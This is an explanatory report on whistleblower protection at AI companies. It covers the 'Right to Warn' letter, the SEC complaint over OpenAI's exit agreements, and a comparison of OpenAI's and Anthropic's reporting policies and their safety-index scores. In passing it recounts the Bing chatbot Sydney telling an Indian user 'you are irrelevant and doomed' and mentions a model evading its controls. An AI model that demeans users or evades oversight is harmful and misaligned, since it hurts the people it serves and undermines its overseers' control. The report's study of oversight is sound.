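The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI. Nanda, the only current employee to sign by name, wrote that he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers and had signed to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. The leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

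The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risk, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. OpenAI had already promised much of this in May. To meet the principle fully, it would also have needed to guarantee that critics could sell their equity at tender offers.

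The second principle is a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An ordinary hotline would probably not be enough, because callers have to trust the company's word that nobody can trace them. A company would need a system that outsiders could inspect, and an outside body that understood the technology and was allowed to see confidential material. OpenAI answered the letter by pointing to its own anonymous "integrity hotline" and to an internal safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*.

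Under the third, staff could raise concerns about risk with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protected trade secrets. A company would have to explain in advance what staff could and could not disclose. For example, it might let a researcher say that a safety test had been too short but forbid her to publish the test questions.

The fourth principle, which caused most of the argument, would stop companies from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risk "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that employees should not release secrets unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

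Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought this would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary. He supported whistleblower protection in some form but warned that leaks from leading AI companies could be dangerous. He argued that AI workers had long been free to discuss the risks in public because they kept confidential information to themselves. If they began sharing it, he predicted, product teams would leave them out of sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with that prediction. She wrote that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

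Achiam overstated how much freedom the signatories wanted, since they put the internal process first. But he identified a real gap, because the letter has no test for when a process is adequate or has failed. An impatient employee and a slow company could each claim to be following its principles. A deadline for the company's reply and an outside body to judge whether the reply was adequate would help. Zvi also thought the fourth principle went too far, though he considered it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who raise an alarm.

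### Few details, and a denial that did not hold

The letter also drew criticism for being vague. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) complained that the signatories did not connect their general fears to particular products or decisions, though it also gave the obvious explanation that their agreements forbade them to say more. That explanation is partly right. OpenAI's May release had lifted the ban on criticism but left ordinary confidentiality in place, so a former employee could call the company reckless but could not describe the internal test that had persuaded him. Barnes thought that confidentiality agreements and the informal power of AI companies, such as their ability to make life harder for a critic's colleagues, discouraged criticism more than non-disparagement terms did. But confidentiality doesn't explain all of the vagueness, since Nanda, for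 one, had no specific warning to give.

Kokotajlo made one specific allegation to The New York Times, which published it on the day of the letter. He said that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. The two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board had not approved the test. Microsoft says the board reviews models above certain capability thresholds before their first release or later deployment.

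Microsoft told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had. A U.S. Senate letter (2024) from Elizabeth Warren's office recorded the confirmation that August, so it came no later than that, although Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* dates it to after a much later investigation by The New Yorker.

Some of the evidence had been public since November 2022, when a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023). Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled those that journalists got from the new Bing a few months later. Only people inside the two companies knew which model might have written the replies and that the safety board had not cleared it.

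Madhyamam's account of The New Yorker's findings suggests that the internal response was weak. OpenAI had advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Hilton said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the deployment at the time, in which case Altman may have had nothing to tell the meeting. Either way, McCauley learned of the bypassed safety check by chance, and the second principle would have given OpenAI's staff a direct way to tell her.

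### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, lawyers who had already filed a whistleblower complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's exit agreements wrote to its chair asking for an investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes their clients as "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. The Washington Post published the letter on 13 July.

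The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule suited OpenAI's case well. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and an agreement can violate it even if the company never carries out a threat. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

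- The non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- Agreements that broke the rule were themselves confidential.
- Employees had to give up any whistleblower award from the SEC.

OpenAI replied that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms and that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency. Neither would necessarily have prevented a penalty. In 2015 the SEC penalized the engineering company KBR over a similar confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording and contact employees who had signed it. In January 2024 the bank J.P. Morgan paid $18 million for violating the same rule. The whistleblowers' lawyers wanted OpenAI fined too, and they wanted all current and past employees notified that the terms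 were void.

The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. Even a successful complaint would have helped only some of the people who signed the June letter, because the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, such as a report that a company misled its investors about safety testing.

### Letters from Congress

In a U.S. Senate letter (2024) dated 22 July, Brian Schatz and four colleagues asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements and to rule out blocking critics from tender offers. Kwon replied on 31 July. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that he pledged not to enforce the agreements. On tender offers, he repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity, which was not what the senators had asked. He also told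 them that OpenAI had opened its anonymous Integrity Line in March 2024. Shortly afterwards, Kokotajlo resigned and the company fired Aschenbrenner.

The next day Grassley (2024), a Republican senator with a long record on whistleblowing, asked for the revised agreements and for how many times since 2023 employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities. His staff had already requested records twice in July. OpenAI had not yet supplied them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). He also cited reports that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

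Warren's office asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board and whether anyone had suffered for making one. The answers would have been more informative than a description of the hotline. Her letter also asked whether the employee handbook or an employment contract governs when the handbook allows a disclosure that the contract forbids.

### What publicity changed and what the law changed

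Publicity changed OpenAI's conduct within days. Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article, and the company released its former staff the day after Vox published the documents. Press attention also preceded Microsoft's admission about India, and in October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. In April 2025 twelve former employees used their new freedom to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, the case in which Markov made his declaration.

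The law had much less effect. Rule 21F-17(a) had been in force since 2011, so it already applied when OpenAI introduced the equity provision in 2019. But the SEC can act on a secret agreement only if someone shows it a copy, and OpenAI's staff had reason to fear losing their equity if they did. The complaint became public two months after the press had exposed the terms. OpenAI gave some written assurances in response to the letters from Congress, and Grassley later sponsored a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

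At the end of 2024, an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn the public about a lawful but dangerous product had no more legal protection than at the start of the year. OpenAI had changed its exit agreements, so she could leave without promising not to criticise the company. But she was still bound by her confidentiality agreement, and her only assurance that she could sell her equity after criticising OpenAI was the company's statement that it did not expect its practice to change.

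## How a concern travels through OpenAI's reporting policy

In October 2024, five months after the press exposed its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its rules for staff who report concerns. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was three pages long and set no deadlines. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which replaced it on 12 January, is 13 pages long and has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns.

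Suppose the San Francisco engineer who could find no record of a biological-weapons test two days before a launch works at OpenAI and looks further. She might find a message in which a manager tells a colleague to mark the test as complete although nobody has run it. OpenAI treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so she would be reporting misconduct. Or she might find that a team ran the test on an earlier version of the model, and doubt that the result still holds. That would be an AI safety concern, which OpenAI defines as a good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society.

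### Misconduct: the false test record

The engineer can report the message to her manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI then describes seven steps:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns a credible allegation to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. It may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.
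3. The investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved.
4. The investigator or another suitable team tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or company policy.
5. The investigator discusses the findings with departments such as human resources, then settles the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
6. OpenAI tells the reporter when it has resolved the issue. Absent extenuating circumstances, it gives her an update within 30 days of the report.
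7. For some kinds of concern, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether she needs support or has suffered retaliation.

The 30-day limit applies to the update, and the investigation can take longer. Even the acknowledgement might arrive after the launch, and OpenAI does not promise to delay a release while it investigates. The engineer should therefore also tell someone who can stop the launch.

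The fifth step could cause trouble if an executive ordered the false entry. OpenAI does not explain who the appropriate manager would be in that case, or who would decide on discipline for the chief executive.

She also can't count on getting the last step, the check. OpenAI offers it for "certain types of concerns" and names retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace, so a concern about a falsified safety test may not qualify. The check also comes early compared with the standard in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. That standard is at least 12 months' monitoring after an investigation. OpenAI does ask staff to get in touch if they suspect retaliation later.

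### AI safety: the outdated test

OpenAI prefers that the engineer raise the outdated test during normal work, such as at a launch meeting, because judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. But she can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time if she is uncomfortable doing that or thinks the issue needs more attention.

Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. OpenAI says the goal is to find out whether "the right decision makers" have decided, or are deciding, with enough information. It says the review is not a formal investigation.

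If the people who approved the launch did not know that the test used an earlier model, the review would have found a real fault, and Compliance could tell them. If they did know and had judged the difference between the two models too small to matter, Compliance could conclude that the right people had made an informed decision and close the review, even if the engineer still disagreed.

Limiting the review in this way makes sense, partly because compliance officers usually can't judge whether a biology result carries over from one model to the next. Researchers also often disagree in good faith, and they might argue less openly if any disagreement could lead to a formal investigation of a colleague. OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. If it did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone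 wrong."

The procedure would have worked well for Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, because a reviewer would have found that the right people had not made the decision. It would have helped Daniel Kokotajlo much less, because he had already urged Sam Altman, who was clearly one of the right people, to spend more on safety.

Compliance may escalate a concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, assigns the Safety Advisory Group to assess proposed releases and advise whether their risks are acceptable. If the group has already recommended the launch, escalating the concern to it would send the concern back to people who have taken a position. The Safety and Security Committee is further from the original decision because it belongs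 to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. But the engineer has no guaranteed way to reach the committee, since Compliance decides whether her concern goes there.

The safety procedure does not include the deadlines that apply to misconduct reports. OpenAI promises only to say when the review has ended, and it warns that some employees will not be satisfied with the result. The lack of deadlines is a serious weakness, because a safety concern about a launch is often more urgent than a complaint about expenses. A reviewer could take six weeks over the outdated test without breaking the policy.

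The engineer would therefore benefit from having her concern treated as misconduct, but the boundary between misconduct and a safety concern is unclear. OpenAI gives noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, its published rules for testing dangerous models, as an example of a safety concern, but an intentional violation of a company safety policy is misconduct. When a test is missing, the engineer may not know whether someone skipped it on purpose, and OpenAI does not explain who decides which procedure applies. If she has reasonable grounds to suspect intent, she should state them in the report.

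A concern about harm that may already have happened could also trigger OpenAI's incident response process. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists employee escalation among the ways OpenAI detects AI safety incidents. Under the incident plan, response teams look for the root cause and the company determines whether it must notify the authorities. An employee who reported seeing a model evade its controls could therefore prompt this kind of investigation, but the engineer who reported the outdated test would not.

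### Anonymous reporting on the Integrity Line

The Integrity Line takes spoken and written reports 24 hours a day. OpenAI (2026) dates the line to April 2024 in its announcement of the revised policy, though Jason Kwon had told senators that it opened in March.

Suppose the engineer reports the outdated test without giving her name. Compliance, which manages the line, may use it to ask which version of the model she means, and she can answer without identifying herself. It may also ask to meet her, but she can refuse. Such lines usually give reporters a private mailbox, which she would have to check for messages. If she never answers, the report may stall, since OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague.

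OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that could identify an anonymous reporter. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave the company full marks for two-way anonymous reporting and for having a channel run by an outside provider. But it gave no marks for independent certification of the system, and the 2026 policy does not provide for any. Staff still have to trust OpenAI's claim that their reports are anonymous, whereas the "Right to Warn" letter asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process so that they would not have to.

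### Whom the policy protects and whom they may tell

The policy covers employees, interns, agents, contract workers and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. To report, they need only a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. OpenAI also forbids retaliation against people who help a colleague report, take part in an investigation or refuse to join in misconduct.

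OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle treatment, such as deliberately isolating someone who raised a concern. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Without some exception like this, raising a concern would shield an employee's poor work from criticism. But PPG also cited poor performance when it fired Wallen Lawson, and a promise not to retaliate does not establish whether that was the real reason.

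The policy's general definition of who is covered does not include former employees. Only the appendix for the European Union includes them, along with job applicants, suppliers and shareholders, where EU law requires it. Kokotajlo and most of the others who signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name had already left their companies. OpenAI asks contract workers to go to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees.

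Staff may report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The company lists the SEC, the federal agencies for job discrimination and labour relations, Congress, and any other government body that enforces laws or has legal authority to receive reports. It also links to the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues and breaches of SB 53. The engineer could call that hotline on the day she found the outdated test.

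Journalists and third-party evaluators are not on the list. The EU appendix states that EU law may protect disclosure to the media or civil society groups in limited circumstances, but staff elsewhere get no equivalent.

### When disclosure is itself misconduct

OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. It also lists using unapproved communication channels and taking company documents outside its computer systems, unless the law protects this removal. A worried employee could easily do all of these. An employee who forwarded evidence to a personal account would risk the same accusation Google made against Margaret Mitchell, and would need a lawyer to tell her whether the legal exception applied.

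In its announcement, OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It says that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, because its technology has implications for national security. The distinction is clear when someone gives model weights to a rival, but much less clear when a safety researcher talks to an outside evaluator, because her job may require her to share information and the policy does not specify how much she may share. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

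In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models from inside the company. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of them, Apollo Research, may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee can confide in an assessor who understands the technology, but the assessor may be unable to make the concern public.

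### What changed after 2024

The table compares the two versions of the policy.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact | Legal | Compliance |
| Acknowledgement | No deadline | Two business days, as an aim, for misconduct |
| Feedback | Case by case, if the reporter gave a name | An update within 30 days for misconduct; notice when a safety review ends |
| Doubts about a launch | Passed to the team responsible for the subject | Compliance reviews who decided and what they knew |
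| Outside recipients | Agencies that enforce laws | Those agencies, Congress and other bodies authorised to receive reports |
| Anonymous reporters | A ban on trying to identify them | A statement that OpenAI cannot access identifying metadata |

The policy has improved most for people with doubts about a launch. In 2024 OpenAI treated product launches as business decisions and referred concerns about them to the teams that managed the subject, so the engineer's report could have gone straight to the people she was worried about. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the older version for lacking detail on protections and sending reports through the legal team. Staff can still report misconduct to Legal, among other places, but Compliance now coordinates the reviews.

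OpenAI also dropped a request that staff not conduct their own investigations. That request would have been awkward for safety researchers, whose job includes investigating problems.

Two changes weakened the policy. The 2026 version no longer explicitly bans trying to identify anonymous reporters, although unmasking someone to discourage further reports might count as retaliation. In 2024, OpenAI described a process that sent certain categories of misconduct directly to the Audit Committee. It now says only that it may notify the committee of serious allegations.

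### AIWI's assessment

AIWI reviewed the 2024 version against the EU's whistleblowing directive and best-practice principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. It sent OpenAI 13 recommendations, five of which it considered critical. In January 2026 AIWI found that the new version at least partly met eight of the 13, including three of the critical ones. These three were a stronger role for Compliance, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and deadlines for communicating with reporters.

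It is hard to tell how much of this was due to AIWI, since OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received AIWI's recommendations. OpenAI's leaders did discuss the recommendations with AIWI. The Information reports that when AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their policies, an unnamed company sent a cease-and-desist letter.

AIWI was probably too generous about the deadlines. It praised them as a remedy for long silences but didn't mention that they appear only in the misconduct procedure, so someone who reports a dangerous model could still hear nothing for months.

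Most of the gaps AIWI found concern disagreements between an employee and the company. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate is not legally binding beyond what statutes already require. The company also does not rule out using attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, to withhold discussions of a report. If OpenAI dismissed the engineer and she sued, those discussions might be her best evidence that her report contributed to the dismissal.

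AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, human resources and the executives. It found no way to appeal an outcome and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. An appeal would matter most in a safety review, where Compliance can close a concern by deciding that the right people have dealt with it. OpenAI could let the reporter ask the committee to review that decision, perhaps with a short deadline when a launch is close.

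Outside the EU appendix, OpenAI does not promise to get a reporter's consent before sharing information that identifies her. AIWI also noted that the policy leaves out several of SB 53's requirements, including monthly updates to the reporter, though OpenAI may follow them in practice. But OpenAI lets all staff use the anonymous line for safety concerns, while SB 53 requires this only for certain workers.

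The last gap is that OpenAI does not commit to measuring how well the system works or to reporting the results to the board, staff or public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many reports the Integrity Line receives, how long they take to resolve or what happens afterwards to the people who make them. Elizabeth Warren's office had asked OpenAI for some of these figures in 2024. The figures would also help employees decide whether to use the line.

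AIWI assessed the policy from its text and called the assessment preliminary. It promised a fuller evaluation but does not appear to have published one, and OpenAI does not appear to have revised the policy since January. By October, AIWI's co-leader Karl Koch had become much more critical. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), he and two co-authors argued that OpenAI had policed its safety staff but not its own behaviour. They were criticising the October dismissals and OpenAI's slow disclosure of security incidents, which AIWI could not have assessed from the policy's text in January.

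## Anthropic's reporting policy, and how companies compare

Anthropic published a reporting policy in December 2025, 14 months after OpenAI, but Anthropic's is much narrower. Staff can use it only to report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary rules for testing and safeguarding models that could cause a catastrophe. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not made public.

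AIWI praised Anthropic as the first AI company to publish such a policy without a scandal or pressure from regulators. Anthropic had no scandal, but it did face some legal pressure. That September, California had enacted SB 53, which requires an anonymous channel. Anthropic published its framework for complying with SB 53 in the same month as the reporting policy.

### From a doubt to the board

Suppose the engineer who cannot find a record of a biological-weapons test works at Anthropic. The RSP covers biological weapons, so a skipped test could be a breach. Under the February 2026 version of the policy, she can raise it in three ways:

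- **Informal outreach.** She asks whether what she has seen might breach the RSP. This does not start an investigation.
- **Email.** She makes a formal report, and the recipient can see who sent it.
- **Anonymous hotline.** She files a report on a website run by NAVEX, an outside company. She can do this from her own computer, and she gets a password so that she can log in later and exchange messages with the investigator.

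Informal outreach suits someone who isn't sure what she has found, but she may mistakenly think she has reported the problem. If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she still has to make a formal report before anyone will investigate.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the RSP, investigates reports by default. Jared Kaplan held the post when Anthropic published the policy. An officer with his technical background can probably judge how much a missing test matters, but a breach would also reflect badly on the officer's own work. The policy therefore allows another leader to investigate instead. In the December version, reports about the officer's own conduct went to Anthropic's president, who is also an executive.

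Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates, and the company must tell it promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material risk. This commitment is firmer than OpenAI's, because at OpenAI the Compliance team decides whether a safety concern reaches the board. But Anthropic's prompt notice is due only after someone finds the report substantiated and the risk material. If the officer wrongly dismissed the engineer's report, the board might not hear of it until the next quarterly update, long after the launch.

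### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic described the February changes in its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It said it had expanded the reporting channels, added the informal route and aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP.

The last change could matter most, because the policy covers only breaches of the RSP, and staff can therefore report less whenever the RSP commits Anthropic to less. The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for retreating in version 3.0 from its earlier commitments to pause development. If the RSP no longer requires Anthropic to stop training a dangerous model, an employee cannot report its failure to stop as a breach. The RSP also changes often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, so an employee may first have to check which version applied at the time.

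AIWI had several questions about the December version that affect how far someone reporting a concern can rely on it. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but it also seemed to cover research partners and outside evaluators, and AIWI asked which ones. It also asked for the legal basis of a statement that the law protects staff who raise RSP concerns internally. AIWI was right to ask, because the RSP is a voluntary policy and California's section 1102.5 protects reports of broken laws. Anthropic would find it awkward to argue later that such a report was unprotected, but a court would not have to accept the company's reading of the law.

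### What the policy leaves out

Anthropic's policy sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or telling the reporter the result, though the board hears about reports every quarter. SB 53 separately entitles some reporters to monthly updates. OpenAI sets deadlines, but only for reports of misconduct.

Many serious concerns also fall outside the RSP. Anthropic says the RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, while cyberattacks and harmful manipulation come under its framework for complying with SB 53. If the engineer's missing test had measured a model's hacking ability, she would probably have had to report it under a different policy.

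Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it has "an internal whistleblowing policy" covering potential violations of law, company policies and its own standards. The policy is not public, so outsiders can't check who investigates a report of fraud or harassment, or what happens if the report concerns the chief executive.

Anthropic describes its main channels for AI safety concerns in general terms. They include the RSP channel, an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of its services, and a forum where staff suggest safety improvements. Anthropic promises confidentiality but describes only the RSP channel as anonymous.

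### The campaign to publish policies

Since July 2025, AIWI's Publish Your Policies campaign has pressed companies to publish these documents. It has more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and legal scholars. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of transparency. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the whole policy, including how investigations work and who has enforceable rights. At Level 2, it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, the share made anonymously, and how many people later left the company after making a report.

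AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their reporting procedures, because these contain no trade secrets. It also points out that other industries already publish this kind of information. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases. AIWI's argument is convincing for the policies themselves, and publication is useful because it lets outsiders find gaps, as they did in Anthropic's policy.

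Level 2 figures would be harder to interpret. A company with few reports might have few problems, or its staff might be afraid to report them. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, in which companies with more reports tended to face fewer fines and lawsuits. Outsiders would therefore learn more from figures on anonymity and on what happened to the people who reported than from a simple count.

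No major AI company has reached Level 2. Anthropic came closest by promising to check compliance with its policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI called this a first among leading AI companies and noted that Anthropic had already shared some information about use of the channel in a review with METR. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no full public policy when the institute collected its evidence in June 2026.

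### How the AI Safety Index scores a policy

The index grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Three of these cover how much of a company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Only the quality of the policy gets a numerical score.

The Future of Life Institute scores quality on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, and gives no points where it has no information. The items fall into five groups: reporting channels, protections for reporters, investigations, oversight of the system, and AI safety. The overall score is the average of the five group averages. AIWI supported this research, so its opinions and the index's scores are not fully independent of each other.

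Most of the items come from ISO 37002, a 2021 international standard for internal whistleblowing systems, along with EU law and guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce. ISO 37002 is guidance for organisations of any kind, so the Future of Life Institute added the AI safety items itself. In July 2025, the institute also scored ISO 37002 on the same scale, as a "gold standard" for comparison. The standard got 8.35, losing points mainly because it has little on appeals or on protection for people who go to the media.

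| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 | Evidence for the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 | Published RSP reporting policy, survey |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 | Survey |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 | Published policy, survey |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 | Harassment policy, survey |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Survey from November 2025 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 0.5 | 0.5 | Code of ethics |
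| Mistral | not scored | not scored | 0.5 | Short public statement |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0 | 0 | 0 | None found |

The order of the top three companies means little. Anthropic leads the table because it has full marks in the AI safety group, where OpenAI has about half. On the other four groups, OpenAI averages 5.4, Google 4.8 and Anthropic 4.6. A fair comparison with ISO 37002 has to use only those four groups, because ISO 37002 has no score for AI safety.

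The 2026 results also seem to contain an arithmetic error. Google scored 10 on all four AI safety items, but the institute gives their average as 9, which was correct in November. With the right average, Google would score about 5.8 overall and come first, although it has published much less of its policy than Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Why the scores moved

The large score increases between July and November 2025 came mostly from survey answers. In July, only two companies answered the whistleblowing questions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Five companies took part in the next survey, and four of them answered those questions (Cumming, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, 2025). Google's score more than tripled and Anthropic's nearly doubled, though neither company had published a new policy. The Future of Life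 Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) noted that Anthropic had no public policy at the time and planned to share more soon.

Answering the Future of Life Institute's questions did not always raise a company's score. xAI told the institute in November that its policy explicitly covered only violations of law, and xAI's score for AI safety fell from 6 to 0.

A company can also describe its own policy too generously. In November, OpenAI chose the survey answer that it broadly protects disclosures to outsiders, including journalists, when internal channels fail, but it mentioned only government agencies in its explanatory note. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for protecting disclosure to the media, then cut the score to 5 in 2026. Even 5 seems too high, since OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

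OpenAI's rise in 2026 reflects a real change in policy. Its new deadlines for misconduct reports raised its score from 0 to 10 on two items and added 0.8 to its overall score, more than its net gain.

Anthropic gained 0.25 for making its policy accessible, 0.25 for having a channel run by an outside company, and 0.4 on the expertise of its investigators. It had left the survey question about that expertise blank in November, and in 2026 it answered that it had AI experts within the whistleblowing function.

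Anthropic may also have lost points by publishing the policy. In November it had full marks for protecting disclosure to the media, after choosing the same survey answer as OpenAI and Google. The institute gave Anthropic 0 once it could read the RSP policy. Google kept its 10 because nobody outside the company could compare its answer with its policy.

Some scores changed only because the scoring did. Google reported no changes to its policy since November, but its score rose by 0.7. OpenAI, Google and Meta fell from 10 to 0 on anonymous two-way reporting in the same edition, although OpenAI's Integrity Line still lets investigators exchange messages with anonymous reporters. The institute was also stricter with some survey answers than with others. Google claimed that it acknowledges reports within seven days and resolves them within 90, but received 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback.

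A few results are consistent enough to trust. The leading companies remain well below the ISO 37002 standard, mostly because they disclose almost nothing about how they oversee their reporting systems. No company in any edition has scored a point for monitoring retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. This is a serious gap because retaliation can come slowly, as an employee's reviews get worse or colleagues stop inviting her to meetings.

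### Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers

Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct, which lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, and on internal policies that outsiders cannot read. An AI engineer of Palestinian heritage is suing Google in a British employment tribunal, claiming that DeepMind dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies firing him for his opinions. AIWI also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three.

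xAI says its employees can warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That would not cover a slow-moving problem, such as weak testing over several model releases. In July 2025, people inside the company leaked documents to Business Insider about "Project Skippy", which asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its Grok model. Staff objected to giving xAI permanent rights over the recordings. The company had not responded publicly by the end of the year.

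The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions. A score of 0 therefore means that outsiders don't know whether either company has a reporting channel. The French company Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy.

Alibaba's code of ethics tells staff to report violations to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation. In 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, and three months later it fired her too, for "spreading false information" and damaging its reputation. It also dismissed ten employees who had publicised the case. An executive who had resigned over the scandal sued her for defamation, denying that he had ignored her complaint.

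### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta's score more than doubled in 2026, to 4.7, after it answered the survey's whistleblowing questions. It said that its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is available to all staff and that its public code of conduct summarises the policy. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta full marks for protecting people who report breaches of the company's AI safety framework. Meta said the policy covered such breaches, but it was still developing the procedure for reporting them. Reports would go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, some of whom might have made the decision being reported.

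Meanwhile, Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, had signed when she left. She later published *Careless People*, a memoir critical of the company. Meta's staff denounced the book on social media, and the company took her to arbitration for breaking the agreement. An emergency ruling forbade her to promote the book or disparage Meta, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

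The ruling was still in force in November 2025, when Wynn-Williams appeared on stage in London with the writer Cory Doctorow. Transformer reports that whenever the conversation came near Facebook, she sealed her lips and gestured for Doctorow to answer. In June 2026, The Guardian reported that her lawyer said he could not promote the book either.

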